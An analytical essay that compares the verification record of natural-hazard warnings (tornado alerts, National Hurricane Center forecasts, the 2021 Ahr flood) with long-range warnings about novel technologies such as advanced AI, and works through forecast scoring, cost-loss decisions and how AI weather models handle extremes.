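# Warnings about recurrent natural hazards and warnings about novel technologies

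## What a warning rests on and how it is scored

A disaster warning is a claim that harm may come, made early enough for people to act. Weather services and tsunami centres routinely issue warnings about hazards that have struck many times before. Scientists and engineers sometimes warn of a disaster that has never happened but that a new technology might cause. The most prominent warnings of this kind today concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Does the success of storm and flood warnings give any reason to believe, or to doubt, warnings about new technologies?

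Warnings about natural hazards have succeeded, though their success is hard to measure. *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), reports that disaster mortality is nearly six times as high in countries with limited warning systems as in countries with more comprehensive ones. This is a correlation, and warnings cannot explain the whole gap, because UNDRR notes that most countries with such systems also have wider strategies for reducing disaster risk, and they probably have sturdier houses too. The World Meteorological Organization's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) counts 119 countries that now report having a system.

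### Alerts and long-range warnings

Most of that record comes from alerts. An alert is a short-range warning about a particular event that has begun or that forecasters expect within minutes to days. For a tornado warning in the United States, a forecaster in one of the National Weather Service's 122 local offices maps the area a storm is likely to cross, and people there take shelter, with luck some minutes before the tornado arrives. The official goal is an average lead time of 13 minutes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, so the service finds out often and quickly whether it was right.

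A long-range warning is a claim, made years ahead of any event, that a kind of disaster can happen and that people should prepare for it. For example, *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, warned governments that synthetic biology, geoengineering, manufacturing outside factories and artificial general intelligence could each cause a global catastrophe. It recommended research, monitoring and a place for these risks on national risk registers, but gave no date or location for a catastrophe. A single year without one is little evidence against such a warning, so the warning is hard to check, as is any honest claim about a rare event.

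The brief offers a precedent in Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons, a long-range warning that came true six years later at Hiroshima. But this is only one case, and people remember the letters that came true, so scoring such warnings properly would also require the letters about super-weapons that never worked.

Some warnings about natural hazards are also long-range, such as when a geologist tells a coastal town that a tsunami could reach it within the century. What happens to such warnings is a closer comparison for warnings about AI than what happens to short-term hurricane forecasts.

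### Frequency and mechanism

A warning about a natural hazard or a new technology can rest on frequency evidence, which comes from how often similar events have happened. If a river has topped its levee in four of the past eighty years, one year in twenty is a sensible first estimate of the risk. Return periods such as the "100-year flood" start from counts like that. A warning can also rest on an argument from mechanism, which traces a known or proposed chain of causes that leads to a disaster, even one that has never occurred. Recurrent hazards have struck often enough for people to count them. A first-of-a-kind threat is a possible disaster of a sort that has never occurred, so a warning about it has to rely mostly on mechanism.

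An estimate based on past cases depends on which cases are included, a set known as the reference class. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, explains that pooling cases into a large mixed sample hides differences and favours the most common situation, while stratifying them into narrow groups of similar cases may leave samples too small to trust. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service had missed its lead-time goal for tornadoes every year since 2011 when they counted all tornadoes, but had met it since 2008 for the severe ones, which average 44 a year. Weaker tornadoes make up 97 per cent of the total, so they dominate the overall result. A first-of-a-kind threat has no past cases of its own kind, so the estimate depends on which wider class one picks, and for AI that choice is disputed.

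Real warnings nearly always combine evidence about mechanisms with evidence about frequencies. Conventional weather models rely mostly on mechanisms. They solve equations for the motion of the air, and *Beyond the record* (2026) observes that these equations don't change when the weather passes a historical record. The newer AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, which is closer to frequency evidence, so one might expect them to fail when the weather is unlike anything in those decades.

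Researchers disagree about whether AI weather models fail on extremes. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2026) found AI models worse than physics-based ones at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, while Olivetti and Messori (2024) found them marginally better on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind events. Part of the problem is that a model trained to minimise squared error, and limited to a single number, predicts something near the average of the possible outcomes, which mutes extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) makes this point and tests models that instead output a range of outcomes with probabilities. These models beat the leading physics-based system on record heat, although at the highest thresholds the ranking sometimes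 depends on which data set is used as the truth. *Beyond the record* reports a similar advantage across most of the variables and lead times it examined. The evidence is thinner for cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds improvements in several respects across 178 cyclones, but the record-heat paper describes performance on such rare events as an open question because the samples are small.

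So data on past events can support forecasts of events somewhat outside the range recorded. Perhaps these events are not very far outside it, since even in a heatwave that breaks a local temperature record, the air behaves as it has in thousands of recorded cases.

Warnings about technology also rest on some experience. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, points out that the engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The essay says their position differs in degree from that of people who warn about AI. That seems right, but the difference is large. The shuttle had flown two dozen times and the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody has observed the disaster that the AI warnings describe.

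How often events have corrected a warning's reasoning matters as much as the mixture of things the warning rests on. Meteorologists test their equations against the weather every day, whereas an untested argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculated probability of a catastrophe is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If a calculation gives a probability of one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, the possibility of a flaw matters far more than the calculated figure. This applies to alarming calculations as well as reassuring ones.

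### The two-by-two table

Once a service has issued enough warnings, anyone can score it with four counts. Imagine a town that receives storm warnings for 1,000 days.

| | Storm came | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 20 hits | 60 false alarms | 80 |
| No warning | 5 misses | 915 correct negatives | 920 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of events that were preceded by a warning (20 of 25 storms, or 80 per cent). The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event (60 of 80, or 75 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of cases without an event in which a warning was issued (60 of 975 days without a storm, or about 6 per cent).

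The hit rate and the false alarm ratio depend only on the hits, misses and false alarms, all of which people tend to notice. The false positive rate also depends on the number of days on which nobody warned and nothing happened. That number is 915 here, but it varies with which days the town counts. If the town counts only the 200 days with thunderclouds overhead, the correct negatives fall to 115 and the false positive rate rises to 34 per cent, even though the warnings and storms are the same.

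Warnings about technology are hard to judge by their record because no one keeps a list of the harmless technologies that nobody warned about. A sceptic can compare the scares that came to nothing with the warnings that came true to get a rough false alarm ratio. But to find out whether people raise the alarm about everything new, one would also have to count the harmless technologies that drew no warning.

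The names of these measures also cause confusion, because "false alarm rate" can refer to two of them. CAWCR's guide gives it as another name for the false positive rate. *False alarms and close calls* used it for the false alarm ratio when it reported that 76 per cent of American tornado warnings in 2003 had no corresponding tornado. A later *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) was subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

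Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right, is a poor measure of how well a service forecasts rare events. The imaginary service was right on 935 days of 1,000, but one that never warned would have been right on 975. Forecasters therefore also measure skill, which is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline such as past averages.

A forecaster can usually raise the hit rate by warning more often, but this also produces more false alarms. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, was missing its target for the tornado false alarm ratio in fiscal 2005 and explained that, with the technology of the time, catching more tornadoes meant more false alarms. Emergency managers and the media had called this "tolerable" in surveys if it brought longer lead times and greater accuracy. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, which included the one at Joplin, Missouri, the false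 alarm ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and lead times fell. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, though the pattern fits forecasters having begun to hold back doubtful warnings. The official US government goals in their evaluation are to detect at least 72 per cent of tornadoes and to keep the false alarm ratio at or below 71 per cent, which means accepting that about seven in ten tornado warnings may be false alarms.

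### When to act on a warning that is probably wrong

Such a goal makes sense because sheltering costs little and a tornado can kill. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, set out the general rule. Let *C* be the cost of protecting, *L* the loss that protection would avoid and *p* the probability of the event. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and someone who protects pays *C* for certain. Protecting is therefore the cheaper course, on average, when

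*p* > *C*/*L*.

If protecting the imaginary town for a day costs 1 and a storm costs it 10 when it is unprotected, the town should protect whenever the chance of a storm is above 10 per cent. After a warning the chance is 20 in 80, or 25 per cent, so the town should protect. Without a warning the chance is 5 in 920, about half a per cent, so it should not. The total cost follows a formula in CAWCR's guide, in which each hit and each false alarm costs *C* (here 1) and each miss costs *L* (here 10). Over the 1,000 days, a town that obeys the warnings pays 80 for protection and 50 for the five missed storms, 130 in all. A town that ignores them pays 250, and one that protects every day pays 1,000. With perfect forecasts, the town would pay 25. Obeying the warnings therefore captures more than half of the possible saving, even though three in four were false alarms. But if protection cost 3 a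 day, obeying the warnings would cost 290, and the town would do better to ignore them.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Each shout costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60 in total, and the three sheep are worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10 per cent likely. The villagers would be better off running even if up to nine shouts in ten were false, but they stopped after two or three false alarms.

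If people behave like the villagers, the best threshold changes. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who comply rises in step with the warning threshold, and when protection is very cheap the best threshold is about 58 per cent, far above *C*/*L*. For rare events, though, raising the threshold recovers little. How strongly real people react is less clear. *False alarms and close calls* questions the conventional belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond, while *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a loss of trust after repeated false alarms in its calculations.

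Rarity makes the rule harder to satisfy. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the condition under which obeying warnings beats doing nothing. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false positive rate, *r* for *C*/*L* and *s* for the base rate (how often the event occurs), it is

*H*/*F* > [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*)/*s*].

In the imaginary town, the right-hand side is about 4.3 and *H*/*F* is 13, so the warnings are worth obeying. If storms were a hundred times rarer and the service were as good as before, the right-hand side would rise to about 444. Obeying would then be worthwhile only if the avoidable loss were more than 300 times the cost of protection. To be worth obeying, a warning about something very rare must therefore come from a very discriminating source or concern a very large loss. Stephenson adds that people who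 mainly fear an extreme total loss, rather than a high average one, should want more warnings. In his example, a false positive rate of 8 per cent minimises the average loss, while a rate of 23 per cent best limits very large losses.

All these calculations start from counts. The town knew that a warning meant a 25 per cent chance because it had records of 80 earlier warnings. The Future of Humanity Institute's brief concedes that historical frequencies cannot supply the probability of a first-of-a-kind threat, and that people cannot learn to cope with one by trial and error. Somebody has to estimate *p* by judgement. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford put the chance of a global catastrophe from technology within a century above 10 per cent. The brief spreads 10 per cent evenly over the century and assumes that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of all future economic activity,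 which it values at $2,000 trillion in present terms. It concludes that insurance would be worth at least $200 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is proportional to the participants' estimate, so an estimate of 0.1 per cent for the century would have given $2 billion a year.

The other inputs are almost as uncertain. *L* is the loss that protection would avoid. Long experience shows that a cellar helps in a tornado, but nobody has seen how well a safeguard works against a kind of disaster that has never happened. *C* may include the benefits that a society gives up by being cautious about a technology. Stephenson's formulas also assume a constant base rate and independent events, which is reasonable for a season of storms. A technology that changes every year has no constant base rate, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no later occasions over which the costs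 could average out.

Another worry about the rule is that if *L* can grow without limit, *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero, and anyone who describes a sufficiently terrible outcome can demand any precaution. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that a big enough possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. It accepts that the objection is reasonable and replies that the decision must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. That was good advice for Challenger, since the engineers knew the seals they were worried about, but it is much less obvious whose expertise would settle the matter for a machine that does not exist yet.

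## Hurricanes: forecasts checked hundreds of times a year

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), a branch of the National Weather Service, forecasts tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Hurricanes and typhoons are strong tropical cyclones. While a storm is active, the NHC issues a new forecast every six hours. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Within five days, forecasters can compare all of these predictions with what the storm did and measure the errors.

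After a storm, analysts reconstruct its path and strength in a record called the best track. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored the 2025 season's forecasts against it. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds. The best track involves some judgement because analysts smooth out short wobbles in a storm's path, and it can be 5 to 10 miles from the storm's actual position at a given hour. The scoring covers only the hours when a tropical cyclone existed, so forecasting that a storm will last a day longer than it does adds nothing to the measured error.

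### Skill against a baseline of past storms

A track error of 50 nautical miles (about 93 kilometres) could be good or bad, since some storms move steadily and others wander. The NHC therefore compares its errors with those of a simple model called CLIPER5, whose name is short for "climatology and persistence". CLIPER5 contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere. It takes facts about the storm itself, such as its present motion, and projects them forward according to how earlier storms behaved. Its developers built the Atlantic version from storms between 1931 and 2004. The skill of a forecast is its percentage improvement on this baseline:

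skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

A perfect forecast scores 100, a forecast as accurate as CLIPER5 scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's mean error 48 hours ahead was 53.4 nautical miles, and CLIPER5's mean error for the same cases was 190.6. The NHC's skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72.0 per cent.

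| Hours ahead | Cases | Mean NHC error (nautical miles) | Mean CLIPER5 error (nautical miles) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 215 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 51.6% |
| 24 | 191 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 63.5% |
| 48 | 148 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72.0% |
| 72 | 111 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71.0% |
| 120 | 64 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63.1% |

Skill here measures how much a forecast improves on CLIPER5, a baseline built from past storms. CLIPER5 exists only because people recorded the paths of Atlantic storms for more than seventy years, and forecasts about advanced AI have no such baseline. The score also gives a rough idea of how much an understanding of mechanism adds to records of past events. CLIPER5 already captures what forecasters can learn from past storms and a storm's present motion, so most of the 72 per cent presumably comes from observing the atmosphere and working out what it will do next.

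Some critics have argued that CLIPER5 is a poor guide to how difficult a season was. An unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009 found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67 per cent of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23 per cent at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baseline is suitable, if imperfect, for judging a whole season but less useful for a single storm.

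### The record in 2025 and over the long run

The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, fewer than the usual 325 or so. Counting each lead time separately, it could check 1,109 predicted positions against where the storms actually went. These checks were not independent, because the season had only 13 named storms and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to go wrong in the same way. Even so, a forecaster with a mistaken idea about how storms move would be unlikely to keep it for long.

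Track errors were smaller than the average of the previous five years at every lead time, although the 48-hour error narrowly missed the government's target of 52 nautical miles. Wind speed forecasts for 60 to 120 hours ahead had errors 40 to 50 per cent larger than the five-year average. The season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles an hour) within a day. Cangialosi and colleagues say the high share of such cases was the main reason the NHC also missed its 48-hour target for wind speed.

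A larger raw error for wind speed did not always mean a lower skill score. At 120 hours, the mean NHC error rose from 13.6 knots in 2020–2024 to 20.4 in 2025. But the error of the intensity baseline, another model built from past storms, nearly doubled from 19.9 knots to 37.8. Skill therefore rose from 32 to 46 per cent even though the forecasts got worse. The skill score is a fair way to judge the forecasters, but the raw error still affects people on the coast.

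The NHC makes enough forecasts to check its probabilities too. Forecasters give each area of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone, in steps of 10 per cent. These chances are well calibrated if, for instance, a cyclone forms in about three out of ten cases given a 30 per cent chance. In the Atlantic in 2025, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, while the seven-day ones were too low at the bottom of the scale. The NHC also uses past forecasts to size the "cone" on public hurricane maps, so that two-thirds of its track errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, this gives a circle with a radius of 62 nautical miles at 48 hours and 200 at 120 hours.

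Atlantic track errors at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75 per cent over the past couple of decades, and those at four and five days have fallen by 60 to 70 per cent in twenty years. Wind speed forecasts have improved more modestly. In 2025 the NHC set records for track accuracy in the eastern Pacific at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, although the five-year averages there had levelled off.

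### What better forecasts save

Better forecasts reduce losses only if people act on them. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, a working paper by Molina and Rudik (2024, revised February 2026), estimates that improvements in wind forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes in the United States by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The total includes damage, deaths, public spending on recovery and the cost of protection beforehand. Earlier versions of the paper give different figures.

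Molina and Rudik use county-level data on the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They compare damage among counties with different forecast errors, adjusting for the actual wind and rain. Strong hurricanes do more damage and are also harder to forecast, so without this adjustment, damage caused by a storm's strength would be attributed to forecast errors. Where the forecast wind was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage was over $220 million higher per county than where the forecast was about right. A forecast cannot alter the storm, so the extra damage must come from what people did or failed to do beforehand. Federal spending fits this explanation, since counties with a forecast of more than 30 metres per second received $36 million more for emergency protection than counties with a forecast of very light winds.

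To value an improvement, they extend the cost-loss rule by assuming that people choose the level of protection that minimises their expected total cost. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the forecast error and *β* is the extra damage for each unit of squared error, a small reduction in *σ* saves 2*σβ* per unit of reduction. The average *σ* in their data is 1.4 metres per second. For counties with hurricane-force winds, *β* is about $5.5 million, so the saving is roughly $15 million per county per hurricane for each metre per second. They then estimate what the 26 hurricanes after 2007 would have cost if wind forecasts had kept improving by 0.4 per cent a year, the rate before Congress ordered a programme to improve them, instead of by about 3 per cent.

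The estimated saving assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, which nobody can check. The federal records also lack dates, so some of the spending counted as protective may have come after landfall. But the improvement programme cost only about $250 million between 2009 and 2019, and even a tenth of the estimated saving would be many times that amount. Better satellites and computers also helped, so the programme probably does not account for all of the improvement.

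In the same data, forecasts that were too high slightly reduced damage. Molina and Rudik warn that this does not justify exaggeration, because needless protection has costs they did not measure and repeated overstatement may reduce trust.

### Models that learn from past weather

In 2025 the NHC used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. These models learn from past weather instead of solving equations. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that AI and conventional models make different types of error, so forecasters benefit from having both.

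Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate individual model for Atlantic tracks at most lead times. At 48 hours its mean error was 41.4 nautical miles, against 49.2 for the NHC on the same forecasts, although the NHC was slightly more accurate at 120 hours. DeepMind has since overtaken the NHC at that range. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, gives figures compiled by the former NHC branch chief James Franklin for the season up to 6 September 2026. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 per cent more accurate than the NHC's, and the two were about level on wind speed.

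Hogsett maintains the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. For storm tracks, the NHC's own 2025 figures don't quite support this, and the 2026 figures so far support it less. His claim that the official forecast is the most consistent is stronger. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track jumped from one run to the next, while the NHC moved its forecast gradually eastward. Franklin thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner, even though DeepMind's average error was lower. An official deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

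*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several NHC co-authors, describes how DeepMind trained its cyclone model on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte table of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The table matters because the global data are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average five-day track error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts run by the European weather centre.

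The model also improved warnings of rapid intensification. It scored 0.5 on the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models. DeepMind's model is also fast enough to produce 1,000 versions of a forecast, where a conventional ensemble has about 50. This helps people who should act on very small probabilities, because 50 versions are too few to estimate a chance of one in a thousand.

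Alet and colleagues say that their results challenge the conventional view that machine learning does badly on extremes. The evidence in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* is more mixed. FGN, a related model trained on gridded global weather data, forecast tracks better than the European ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. To correct weak forecasts of extreme storms, DeepMind added a table of real storms, including extreme ones, to the training data. That seems to work well, but it doesn't show how such a model would handle a storm stronger than any in that data.

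### Withholding the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The team trained versions of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, on different selections of global weather from 1979 to 2015.

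The researchers trained one version on all the data and another on only the moments when sea-level air pressure stayed at or above 988 hectopascals throughout the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, so this cut removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. To check that any failure was not simply due to having less data, the researchers also trained a control version that lost the same amount at random but kept every strong storm. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

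The version without strong storms failed on all 20. Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day, and both the full version and the control predicted this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. None of its forecasts for the 20 storms reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few came close, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. When the researchers started the forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken.

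This kind of error is especially dangerous for a warning service. A town would have prepared for a moderate storm and met a devastating one, with no sign in the forecast that anything was wrong. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem either, because the deprived version did about as well as the others on everyday global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the tracks of the strongest ones.

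The model did apply some of what it learned in one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. Each version's training data still included strong storms from elsewhere, and each correctly forecast that the Category 5 storms would intensify in the ocean whose strong storms had been left out. Both did worse overall than the full version, but the results were about equal on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms.

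The model could not apply what it had learned from storms outside the tropics to strong tropical cyclones. Its training data excluded those cyclones but included many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, while a mid-latitude storm draws its energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, so wind and pressure behave differently in the two. The same problem can arise in choosing a reference class for a new threat, because cases that look alike on one measure may work differently and so be poor guides to each other.

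The experiment tested one model, FourCastNet, on one kind of weather. FourCastNet is less advanced than DeepMind's current system. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they had not tested this. The result also concerns a system that learned entirely from past cases. It is a reason not to dismiss a warning merely because the record contains nothing like it, but it does not establish that any particular warning of that sort is right.

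Physical theory can partly make up for the lack of historical examples. According to *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, the climate scientists Lin and Emanuel described gray swans in 2015 as events that history alone would not predict but that may be foreseeable when history is combined with physical knowledge. They used models that combine the two to estimate storm surges higher than any on record, and they argued that such a prediction is useful only if it includes a probability, such as a one in a thousand chance each year. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI weather models, in which a physics-based model generates extreme storms to add to the training data.

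## River floods: estimating what the record does not contain

German law restricts building on land that a 100-year flood would cover, so engineers have to estimate how large such a flood would be. They often have to do this for rivers with less than a century of measurements, so the record may well not include a flood of that size. Their estimate serves as a long-range warning to everyone who lives nearby.

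### From yearly peaks to a 100-year flood

The US Geological Survey (USGS) defines a 100-year flood as one with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any given year. The name suggests regular spacing, but the reference article *100-year flood* gives gaps of 37 to 192 years between such floods on the Danube at Passau from 1501 to 2013. If *T* is the return period, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is

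1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*.

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year without a flood of that size. Over 30 years, the length of many mortgages, the chance of at least one 100-year flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 per cent. *Drawing a better understanding of flood quantiles from a bag* (Poulard, Renard and colleagues, 2023) simulates centuries of floods, first with coloured marbles and then with a computer. On average, about a quarter of the simulated centuries contain two or more 100-year floods. Two such floods in one lifetime therefore don't prove that an estimate was wrong, which also makes a wrong estimate hard to detect.

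To estimate the size of the flood, hydrologists take the river's highest discharge (the volume of water passing each second) in every year on record. They fit a curve to these yearly peaks, often one called the generalised extreme value distribution, and follow it out to the discharge that the river has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. For long return periods that discharge is roughly

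*x* = *μ* + *σ*(*T*^*ξ* − 1)/*ξ*,

where *μ* sets the size of a typical yearly peak, *σ* sets how much the peaks vary, and *ξ* sets how quickly floods grow as they become rarer. Fifty or seventy peaks are enough to estimate *μ* and *σ* fairly well. They are much less help with *ξ*, which depends on the few largest floods, and *ξ* matters most for the rare floods that people want to know about.

The method assumes that the years on record are a representative sample of the river's floods, and that the process producing them isn't changing. The second assumption appears to have failed on the Aare at Bern. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022) fits a curve to the yearly peaks there from 1930 to 1958. From 1999 onwards, the river exceeded the resulting 100-year level several times. The estimate had been fairly stable until then, which suggests that the river or its weather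 had changed, though chance is hard to rule out. The paper's own model predicts extreme discharges one day ahead from recent rain and river flow, which is useful for issuing alerts but not for deciding where a town should build.

### The floods missing from the Ahr's record

The years on record for the Ahr, a small river in western Germany, were not a fair sample of its floods. The river runs 86 kilometres through the Eifel hills to the Rhine, and the yearly peaks used for its gauge at Altenahr begin in 1946. *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, gives the pre-July 2021 estimate of the 100-year discharge as 241 cubic metres per second. The highest discharge measured by then was 236, in June 2016. That was roughly a 100-year flood by the statistics of the time, so residents could reasonably have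 thought they had already seen about the worst flood of their lifetimes.

The flood of 14–15 July 2021 was about four times as large. In *Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, the state environment agency's report, Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues (2022) estimate that the flow at Altenahr peaked at 750 to 1,000 cubic metres per second. The water there rose to about 10 metres, while the previous record was 3.7 metres. Debris blocked the bridges and held the water back, and without it the water level would have peaked 2 or 3 metres lower.

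In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) fitted the standard curve to the 74 yearly peaks from 1946 to 2019. The curve matched the peaks very well and gave a 100-year discharge of 227, close to the official figure. But it also implied that a flood like the one in 2021 should occur less than once in 100 million years. Its good fit to ordinary floods was therefore no evidence that it could correctly estimate how often extreme floods occur.

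The valley had had such floods before. A house in Dernau, a few kilometres downstream of the gauge, has marks showing how high the water came in 1804 and 1910. In 2014, seven years before the disaster, the geographers Roggenkamp and Herget published estimates of the old discharges based on marks like these. They estimated that the 1910 flood reached about 500 cubic metres per second at Altenahr and the 1804 flood about 1,090, with a possible range of 850 to 1,440 for 1804.

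Vorogushyn and colleagues added five historical floods to the record. For the undocumented years in between, they drew peaks at random from the modern measurements, which assumes that ordinary years in the nineteenth century were much like ordinary years since. They also started the series some years before 1804, because starting it with that year's great flood would have made great floods look too common. The 100-year discharge rose to 315, and the estimated return period of the 2021 flood became much shorter.

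| Basis of the estimate | Return period of the 2021 flood at Altenahr |
|---|---|
| Gauge record, 1946–2019 (Vorogushyn and colleagues) | more than 100 million years |
| Gauge record and five historical floods (Vorogushyn and colleagues) | about 8,600 years (90 per cent range 2,600 to 58,700) |
| Gauge record, historical floods and the 2021 flood itself (Berkler and colleagues) | about 850 years |
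| The same, with separate curves for summer and winter (Berkler and colleagues) | 450 to 550 years |

Between the first two rows, *ξ* rose from 0.06 to 0.26. The published discharges imply that *μ* and *σ* hardly changed, so nearly all of the change comes from *ξ*, the one parameter that a short record cannot determine precisely. Berkler and colleagues also assume a slightly smaller peak for 2021, which explains some of the difference between the second and third rows.

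The last row reflects a different problem. Most of the Ahr's yearly peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that unusual weather or an unusual kind of runoff causes the largest floods. If so, most of the 74 measured peaks are a poor guide to the largest floods, and another century of winter floods would not have improved the estimate much.

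Officials had reasons for leaving the old floods out. German guidance on flood maps did not require them, turning flood marks into discharges takes a lot of work, and engineers have straightened and dammed many rivers since. But the maps left them out too. For its "extreme" scenario on the Ahr, the state multiplied the 100-year discharge by 1.26 to get about 300 cubic metres per second. Three floods since 1804 have exceeded that. The extreme map showed fairly little danger to the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, home to 69 of the 134 people who died in the valley in 2021. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated the 1804 flood, the water covered almost as much of the town as the 2021 flood did.

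Researchers in Karlsruhe pointed out the missing floods within weeks of the disaster, in CEDIM's *Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021* (2021). The state has since raised the official 100-year discharge to 500, about double the old figure. A 2026 study of floodplain sediments, announced through the German press service idw, found traces of the 1804, 1910 and 2021 floods and of an unknown one from around the end of the fifth century. Four layers of sediment are too few to give a precise return period, but they are enough to rule out one of 100 million years. US guidelines for estimating floods already cover historical, sediment and botanical evidence, according to *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C*, a notice from the Association of State Floodplain Managers.

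### The alerts on the Ahr

Forecasters predicted flooding more than a day ahead, though they underestimated it. In the sequence Berkler and colleagues describe, the European Flood Awareness System sent a flash-flood notice at 11:25 on 13 July for an area that included the Ahr. Late the next morning, the state's forecasting centre set its early warning for the Eifel rivers to red. At 17:17 it raised the warning for the Ahr to purple, the highest level, which also triggered messages through the warning app KATWARN.

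In the morning the centre expected the river to reach about 2.5 metres at Altenahr, well below the 2016 record. At 19:57 it published a forecast of 5.3 metres, and the river passed that level within 50 minutes. At 20:43 it forecast 6.9 metres. Two minutes later the gauge gave its last reading, 5.75 metres, before the flood destroyed it. The forecasts never went much above 7 metres, but the river peaked at about 10 metres at around two in the morning. Much of the error arose because the rainfall was mostly near or above the top of the range in the weather forecasts.

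Berkler and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted a 10-metre peak from the available data, but that the various systems had given plenty of signs of a very large flood. Their conclusion warrants some caution because the agency was reviewing its own work. The timing supports their conclusion, though, since the highest alert came more than three hours before the gauge failed.

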